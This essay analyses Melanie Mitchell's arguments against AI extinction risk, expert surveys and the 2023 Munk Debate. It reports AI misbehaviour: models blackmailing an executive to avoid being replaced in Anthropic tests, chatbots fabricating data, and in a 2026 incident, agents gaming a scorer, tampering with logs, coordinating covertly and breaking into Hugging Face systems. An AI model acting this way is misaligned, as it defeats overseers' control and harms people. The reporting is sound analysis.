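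Mitchell was disputing such warnings before ChatGPT appeared. She thinks that the best-known scenarios rest on a confused idea of intelligence, that campaigners have exaggerated how many experts are alarmed, and that people see humanlike motives in machines that don't have them.

### Can a machine be superintelligent without common sense?

Much of the argument about extinction goes back to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Mitchell summarizes it in her December 2022 Quanta Magazine column, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. His instrumental convergence thesis is that an intelligent agent will try to survive, improve itself and acquire resources as long as these help it reach its final goal, which they do for almost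 any goal.

Bostrom's example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. It uses its intelligence to gain power and turns the world's resources into paper clips, and humanity dies out. Stuart Russell, co-author of a widely used AI textbook, imagines a climate-control system told to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels. The system concludes that it should reduce the human population to zero.

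Mitchell objected in 2021 that the machines in extinction warnings are an odd mixture, supposedly far more intelligent than people but lacking basic common sense, and still as fast, precise and programmable as an ordinary computer. In the Quanta column, she also rejected the idea of a superintelligence that has no goals of its own until people insert one, because she sees intelligence as bound up with values and culture. She thinks a generally intelligent system would much more likely have to develop its goals through a social and cultural upbringing, as people do.

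Mitchell accepts that machines can misinterpret instructions. In the column she describes a programmer who wanted his Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to stop bumping into furniture. He rewarded it for speed and penalized it for collisions with its front bumper, so it learned to drive backward. But a Roomba does not understand why its owner dislikes collisions, and Mitchell doubts that a machine with so little understanding could surpass people at every cognitive task.

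Defenders of the scenarios reply that knowing what people want is different from caring about it. A swindler may understand what his victims want and use that to rob them. A paperclip machine could likewise know that people would hate its plan, which would give it a reason to hide the plan.

Russell gives a more mathematical version of the argument, which AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) quotes. Suppose a machine can affect *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is less than *n*. It will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because it will accept any change in them for even a tiny gain on the objective. In the climate example, the objective includes carbon dioxide but not the number of living people. Teaching the machine more about human values would improve its predictions of how people will react, but would not change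 its objective.

This reply answers the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't show that anyone will build such a machine. The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible in principle, not which goals a real system would acquire in training. Mitchell may be right that a system that learned from human culture would pick up something like human goals. Her point about inserting goals is less reassuring, because if engineers can't insert a goal into a system, they can't deliberately give it a good one.

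Mitchell is quite pessimistic about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions and values. In 2022, many alignment researchers put their hopes in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's preferences from their behavior instead of being given an objective. Researchers had used related methods to teach robots to do backflips, by asking people which short clips looked best. The writer Brian Christian hoped to progress from teaching machines "backflip" to teaching them "kindness". Mitchell thought this underestimated the difficulty. Even truthfulness depends on context, since we also want an assistant to protect privacy, avoid insults and sometimes keep someone safe. She concluded that researchers can't even define the alignment problem without a better theory of intelligence. People who fear extinction could agree with most of this and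 find it alarming.

The paperclip machine now looks dated in one respect, because chatbots usually understand what a loosely worded request means. But they also provide some evidence that a machine can understand what people want without caring about it. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reports tests in simulated companies in which models acknowledged ethical constraints in their written reasoning and then took harmful actions anyway. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because written reasoning is an imperfect record of what happens inside a model.

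### Do half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction?

In 2023 Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, told audiences that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that humans would go extinct because they could not control AI. The physicist Max Tegmark made a similar claim in *Time*. Mitchell checked the claim in a newsletter post that year.

The figure came from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in the summer of 2022. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. The group asked how good or bad the long-run effect would be if machines outperformed people at every task. Of the 559 who answered, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, while 25% put the chance at zero.

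Harris was using a different question, about human inability to control AI leading to extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Only 162 people answered it, a response rate of 4% by Sundin's calculation. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* quotes Mitchell's observation that just 81 people gave a figure of 10% or higher. That is half of those who answered but only about 2% of those contacted.

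That last figure is misleading. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that many questions were assigned to random subsets of respondents so that the survey could include more questions. The other respondents never saw this one. A random group of 162 represents all the respondents fairly well, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The serious doubt is whether the 83% of researchers who never replied to the survey might be less worried than those who did.

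Grace's defense on this point draws mainly on the larger survey of October 2023, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to about 20,000 researchers and got 2,778 replies. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had given it little or no thought gave the same median estimate as everyone else, a 5% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment.

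The table compares the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to each outcome.

| Outcome | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 48% of 559 | 38% of 2,704 |
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | under half of 149 | 47% of 1,321 |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | 50% of 162 | 51% of 661 |
| AI advances cause it within a hundred years | not asked | 41% of 655 |

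The larger survey makes it hard to dismiss the result as the opinion of 81 people. It also shows how unreliable the estimates are. Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way. Yet in 2022 the median estimate was 10% for the first and 5% for the second. AI Impacts suggests that this may be noise, since different people answered the two questions, or that the more vivid story may have seemed more probable.

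In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, says she ignored her invitation to take the survey because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspects that those who reply are more junior or more eager to be heard. But Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes.

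Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey with lower figures, in which "superforecasters" gave a median 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%. Their own respondents were also less alarmed than the headline suggests. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 55% thought people's concerns about future AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the research. But 54% said Russell's argument raises a very important problem or one of the most important in the field.

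Mitchell was right to object to the slogan, which presented half of a small group of respondents as half of all AI researchers. A more careful claim is still striking, since between 38% and 51% of the researchers who replied in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction. Grace doesn't treat these guesses as reliable forecasts, but thinks they are mainly useful for refuting the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried.

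Douglas Hofstadter, Mitchell's former adviser, was among those who became much more worried in 2023. He had been uneasy for years, partly because he feared that machines might match human creativity with methods so simple that they would make the mind seem trivial. In 2014 he told a group of Google engineers that he was terrified, a scene that opens Mitchell's 2019 book. In 2023 he said publicly that AI might soon eclipse humanity. Hofstadter shares Mitchell's view of thought as analogy-making but not her conclusion about the risk, so that view alone doesn't lead to it, though his change of mind isn't evidence of how large the risk is.

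### Are lying and blackmailing chatbots playing a part?

In July 2025 Mitchell wrote a post called "Lying, gaslighting, & blackmailing", which directed readers to her last column for *Science*. The column begins with a colleague who asked Claude to collect data from a website. According to the passage that appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *Why AI chatbots lie to us*, Claude returned perfectly formatted results that were entirely fabricated, and later apologized for its "fictional participant data". ChatGPT similarly told a writer that it had read every word of her essays, which it could not open, and quoted lines that weren't in them.

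Mitchell (2025), in *人工智能聊天机器人为何会撒谎*, the Chinese translation of the column, then describes the tests at Anthropic. The testers told a model that it was "Alex", an AI that handled email at a fictional company and had the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that the company was going to replace Alex with a system that suited its new global outlook, and that the chief executive was having an affair. Anthropic ran this kind of scenario 100 times per model and found that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, and three other companies' models in about 80%.

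Mitchell thinks there is a simpler explanation for the model's behavior than a fear of dying. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing is good at playing whatever character its prompt describes. Anthropic advises customers who want financial analysis to tell Claude that it is the chief financial officer of a fast-growing company. The Alex prompt cast the model as an AI facing shutdown, a familiar character in science fiction, and gave it the material for blackmail. Anthropic acknowledged that putting so much important information close together might have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model tends to use whatever the story has given it.

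The other part is feedback. After the initial training, people compare the model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. People tend to prefer answers that are polite, encouraging and in line with their own opinions, so models learn to flatter, and sometimes to invent a result when they can't do the job. This explains the fabricated data and the unread essays better than role-play does.

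Anthropic has since found some support for the role-play explanation. According to IFLScience's *Anthropic thinks their chatbot chooses evil*, the company concluded that its model had most likely learned from science fiction how an AI is expected to behave. The model was also a little more likely to attempt blackmail when it was given a fictional name such as Alex.

Mitchell made the same argument about chatbots' supposed hidden agendas in "Magical Thinking on AI", her September 2025 reply to Thomas Friedman. According to The Decoder, she also worried that such myths would shape public understanding because Friedman has so many readers. Her complaint about motives has support among researchers. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts from the 1960s onward to teach apes language, and argues that both relied on flawed methods.

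But Mitchell warns in the *Science* column that misbehavior can do real damage whether it comes from role-play or from eagerness to please. A blackmail email, for example, can cause harm even if the model that sent it was playing a villain. She agrees with researchers who think that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in the world on their own), and she wants AI to remain under human control. That is a stricter policy than most AI companies would accept.

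### What happened at Hugging Face?

When Mitchell wrote the column, models had resorted to blackmail and resisted shutdown only in tests, but she warned that the move toward agents might reveal more misbehavior. A year later, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behavior with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), as reproduced by beSpacific. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports under the same title that the agents worked out a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours. The agents then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting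 the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not approved. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 agents took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the scoring program worked. noze also reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so the record of what the agents did was partly unreliable.

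Role-play explains this incident less well than it explains the blackmail. Nobody had given the agents a script about an AI in danger, though a hacking test does prompt a model to act like a hacker. Feedback during training is a better explanation, because a model rewarded for high scores can learn to pursue them by whatever means work, just as a model trained on human approval can learn to flatter. Mitchell's general approach of looking for causes in training instead of hidden desires therefore still accounts for the incident quite well.

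Her opponents' argument also holds up. Russell had written that the concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". A system that pursues a goal persistently and competently can do harm whether or not it truly "wants" anything. The agents didn't need to hate anyone or fear death to seek access to other people's computers. They did so because it might help them with a test, which is a small example of what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts.

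METR's report, reposted on LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, quotes one agent that noticed what another was doing, called it malicious and declined to take part. So at least one agent had the common sense that Mitchell says the paperclip machine lacks. This doesn't show that the hundreds of others understood the attack in the same way and carried on anyway, but access to the same human knowledge evidently wasn't enough to stop them.

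Breaking into a company's computers while pursuing a test score is far from causing extinction, which would require defeating every human attempt to resist. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport responded to the extinction warnings from Anthropic employees in September 2026. He argued that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is able to create superintelligent AI, but that their efforts can still cause harm. He disagrees with Hubinger about how capable these systems can become, and the absence of humanlike motives doesn't settle that disagreement.

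## What did the 2023 Munk Debate show, and how did critics answer Mitchell?

Mitchell has argued against AI extinction warnings twice in the Munk Debates, a Canadian series on public questions. She first did so on the series' podcast in February 2021, against Stuart Russell. According to CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), a notice from his research center at Berkeley, Russell argued that trying to build truly intelligent machines was "one of the great existential risks of our time".

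Russell compared the danger to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and so lost his food and family. An AI told to maximize clicks on a web page would likewise treat everything else as worthless. According to the Computing Community Consortium, Mitchell replied that superintelligence was too far off to be a short-term risk. She was more worried about surveillance, biased systems and the use of untrustworthy AI.

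A LessWrong post, *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, suggests that Russell and Mitchell meant different things by "intelligent". Russell meant the ability to steer events toward almost any goal, while Mitchell meant something closer to being helpful, which includes understanding what people really want. The post questions whether they disagreed about powerful autonomous machines at all. That goes too far, because they also disagreed about how soon such machines might exist, which doesn't depend on how "intelligent" is defined.

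### The four speakers in Toronto

The second, much bigger debate took place on June 22, 2023, before a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. Mitchell and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, opposed the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, supported it. Bengio, LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, recorded interviews with all four debaters before they went on stage, and The Hub, a Canadian news site, published them.

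Tegmark described three ways in which AI could wipe people out. A system might relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with ours, much as people have driven species extinct by clearing forests for money. Somebody might tell an obedient superintelligence to kill as many people as possible. Or AI might outcompete people. Companies, armies and governments run by people would lose to those run by AI, until people were neither in control nor needed. This last route requires no malice or malfunction, and Tegmark thought it the most obvious and the least discussed.

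Bengio's main worry was that once very powerful AI is widely available, someone will misuse it, on purpose or by mistake. He also appealed to instrumental convergence, warning that a machine with the goal of surviving might try to control people. He didn't think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself, and he didn't know whether the abilities it lacked, such as deliberate reasoning, would take a few years or decades to develop. But he would be worried even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, because after decades governments had done "not much" about climate change.

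LeCun saw safety as an engineering problem. Asking in 2023 how to make human-level AI safe, he said, was like asking in 1930 how to make turbojets safe, before anyone had built one. He expected engineers to start with systems much less intelligent than people, test them in isolation, and make them smarter step by step. They would build in objectives and constraints and leave out the drive to dominate that evolution gave some social animals. He also said that if dangerous people got hold of powerful AI, the more numerous good people would have better AI.

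LeCun conceded, however, that LLMs are "intrinsically unsafe" and would remain so if they ever reached human level, which he didn't expect. He bet that more controllable systems would replace them within five years. Three and a half years later, the leading systems are still LLMs, so his reassurance applies to systems that companies haven't built. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents also got out of their test and into Hugging Face's computers, which weakens the case for testing in isolation.

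Mitchell told Griffiths that AI systems had no desires or agency of their own and were tools that people use. She thought misuse was the only plausible route to catastrophe, but doubted that AI would give a murderous group a unique new power. Such a group, she argued, would also have to get through many layers of institutions and technology. She said complex systems are resilient as well as fragile. In her view, AI could spread disinformation, magnify bias and perhaps disrupt economies, but none of this would threaten humanity's existence.

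The resilience argument is worth taking seriously because extinction scenarios often leave out what everyone else would be doing. It works best against a sudden attack and less well against Tegmark's third route, in which institutions choose to hand over control because they benefit from it. When Griffiths put that scenario to her, Mitchell answered with a forecast that AI would not become capable and autonomous enough in the near future. The claim that AI systems are only tools has also become less accurate, at least as a description of what they do, because companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

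LeCun and Mitchell opposed the resolution for different reasons. He expected human-level machines and trusted engineers to control them, while she didn't expect such machines in the foreseeable future, so a listener could reject either argument and still be persuaded by the other.

### What did the audience vote show?

Munk audiences vote before and after each debate, and the side that gains support wins, even if most people still disagree with it. Before this debate, 67% supported the resolution, 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a 3% swing and a win for Mitchell and LeCun.

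The winning side failed to convince most of the audience, though the reported final counts differ. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, reports that the voting system apparently broke down at the end, so the organizers asked the audience to vote later by email. He first gave the result as 61% to 39%, the figure at the end of the video. A reader then quoted the organizers' updated tally of 64% to 36%, which the organizers described as a 4% gain, probably because of rounding.

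A change of three points is small. In Open to Debate, an American series with a similar method, the winning side gains an average of 10.3 percentage points among people who have made up their minds. Nobody has reported how many people answered the Munk email. If 500 did, and they were a random sample of the audience, chance alone could easily have moved the result by four points. They probably weren't a random sample, since people who answer an email may differ from those who don't.

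The starting position also matters. According to *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results*, the economist Robin Hanson has pointed out that defending an initially unpopular position is one of the best predictors of victory in such votes. If one in ten people on each side in Toronto had switched at random, about seven of every 100 voters would have left the larger side and about three would have joined it. That would have turned 67–33 into 64–36, the official result, even if no one had made a good argument.

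A small swing also doesn't mean that few people changed their minds. Munk Debates (2023) posted a summary of an article in The Hub saying that only 3% of the audience had changed their minds, but the swing measures only the net change between the two sides. Open to Debate's *Thoughts From The Lectern* describes a debate in which 8% of the audience switched from one side to the other and another 8% switched in the opposite direction. The Toronto vote is therefore weak evidence about persuasion and no evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

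### How did the two sides talk past each other?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who supported the resolution, published a detailed account of the debate within a week. He thought the speakers were often answering different questions. One confusion was whether to count future efforts to prevent a disaster. Fires rarely spread through modern cities, so an outsider might not consider them much of a threat, but the fire chief has to take the threat seriously so that they don't spread. LeCun, like the outsider, counted on future efforts to prevent a disaster, while Bengio and Tegmark treated the threat as serious so that people would make those efforts.

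Byrnes exempts Mitchell from this, because she denied any such risk in the foreseeable future. But she had told Griffiths that she was "very optimistic" about governments regulating AI, and agreed with him that regulation had kept gene editing from becoming the threat many people feared. So her confidence rested partly on people taking precautions, which they are less likely to do if they think there is nothing to worry about.

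The speakers also argued about dates and about LLMs, although the resolution mentioned neither. Byrnes observes that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. He also complains that all four speakers moved from whether the risk exists to what governments should do about it. Byrnes himself believed the danger was very large, but was weakly against a proposed ban on large training runs.

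Byrnes then identified four beliefs that he thought Mitchell's view depended on. The first is that we can be 99% sure dangerous AI is more than 30 years away. Byrnes agreed with Mitchell that LLMs were a dead end, but he thought nobody could be that sure, because other researchers were working on causal reasoning, intuitive physics and learning through a body. The second is that 30 years counts as the foreseeable future, as it does for climate policy and pensions. Mitchell gave neither a date nor a probability, so the figures are Byrnes's guess at what her position requires. Still, calling the risk negligible requires some such confidence, and the pace of progress since 2023 has made it harder to defend.

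Byrnes's third point, the usual reply to Mitchell's common-sense objection, is that knowing what people value is different from being moved by it. His fourth is about evidence. According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, Mitchell insisted that assessments of the threat should be based on science and empirical data instead of speculation. Byrnes asks us to imagine astronomers watching a fleet of alien spaceships approach the Earth. Nobody would call the danger negligible, even without a tested mathematical model of it.

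Mitchell could fairly answer that the astronomers in his story can see the fleet, while in 2023 she disputed that anyone had seen anything comparable. But the example does show that a lack of data on past extinctions by AI can't be enough to dismiss the risk, since such data could never arrive in time to be useful.

### Why did Bengio and Tegmark fail to persuade more people?

Von Wendt, who does public outreach on AI safety and calls himself heavily biased, had expected an easy win for Bengio and Tegmark. He suggests that their opponents benefited from disagreeing with each other, because Mitchell's flat dismissal made LeCun look moderate, while Bengio and Tegmark had almost identical views. Mitchell also made points familiar to everyone, for example that people have always feared new technology and that the media exaggerate. Von Wendt thinks Bengio and Tegmark should have introduced instrumental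 convergence early and answered these familiar points directly.

This is useful advice to a debater, but the defeat it explains may have been only noise. Von Wendt himself calls his reasons "highly speculative". One reader disagreed with him, saying that Tegmark mostly appealed to authority and shifted the burden of proof, and that LeCun and Mitchell made the best points. Bengio corrected von Wendt in the comments. Von Wendt had written that Bengio put the risk of catastrophe at 10% to 50%, but that range was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop.

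On the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, Tim Scarfe and David Foster sided firmly with Mitchell. They objected that Tegmark gave no credible mechanism for extinction and that Bengio had no evidence that machines would develop a desire to survive. They also found LeCun too vague about why nobody should fear superintelligence. They concluded that no speaker had made a credible case that today's AI is an existential threat. But the resolution was about where research is heading, and Bengio had said outright that GPT-4 was not dangerous by itself.

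The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience and opposed the resolution both before and after the debate. In *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*, he wrote that all four speakers were too superficial to convince anyone and that LeCun's request to trust the engineers made him nervous. His own argument was that a superintelligence considering whether to build a smarter successor would face the same control problem we do, so it might stop or go slowly. That is a good reason to doubt a sudden intelligence explosion if the machine is cautious and makes the decision itself, but a weaker one if competing companies decide when to build the next system.

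### How did Bengio answer the skeptics in writing?

Two days after the debate, Bengio (2023) published *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a dialogue between a skeptic and someone who shared his worries. In an answer that bears directly on Mitchell's case, he argued that an AI doesn't have to surpass people at everything to be catastrophically dangerous, and that it doesn't need a body, because it can manipulate people or pay them to act for it. If he is right, showing that AI lacks some human ability is not enough to show that it is safe. Bengio also argued that even a small probability of catastrophe deserves attention because the possible loss is so large.

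One objection to that last step is that any sufficiently awful scenario, however unlikely, could then justify unlimited resources. Bengio (2024) addressed this objection, usually called Pascal's wager, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, along with the objections that AGI is far off and that a superintelligence would be kind. He pointed to the speed of recent progress. The wager is a fallacy when the probability is tiny and no evidence supports it, so this part of the dispute depends on how probable the catastrophe is, which the four speakers had disagreed about from the start.

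Each side also had a psychological explanation for the other, which may account for why intelligent people disagree but can't show who is right. Mitchell told Griffiths that AI researchers want to believe their work matters, and that "powerful enough to destroy humanity" makes great marketing. Bengio's experience was nearly the reverse. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he says he had known some of the safety arguments for years but took them seriously only when he thought about the future of his children and grandchild. He adds that the change wasn't easy because he had been a great champion of the technology.

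### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Finally, Mitchell argued that calling AI an existential threat misleads people about what it can do, draws attention away from harms such as disinformation, and could deprive humanity of some of AI's benefits.

Byrnes replies that, by the same logic, climate change distracts from obesity, and obesity from something else. He adds that present and future dangers share some causes, such as the difficulty of understanding why a large neural network does what it does. His most important reply is that the argument assumes the resolution is false. If AI had a more than 10% chance of causing extinction within 50 years, as Byrnes believed, it would deserve attention even if other problems then got less. One of his readers objected that attention is limited and that societies should set priorities. That is true, but they have to estimate the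 risk before they can set them.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people, they showed participants headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern throughout.

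This is good evidence against the simplest version of Mitchell's claim, that one fear pushes out another in people's minds. It is less informative about legislators, journalists and research funders, who have limited time and money and may have to choose between risks. Reading a few headlines is also different from following years of coverage. Mitchell could still be right about a particular budget or bill, but she would need to show what concern about extinction had displaced.

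### Where do the four stand in 2026?

Mitchell still thinks talk of scheming machines misleads the public and politicians, though she wants AI to remain under human control. LeCun has left Meta and founded a company that builds AI around world models, which are internal representations of how things work that a system can use to predict and plan. Tegmark leads the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public supports it. Bengio has founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI. In "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies" (October 2026), he urged safety-minded staff to quit the leading AI companies.
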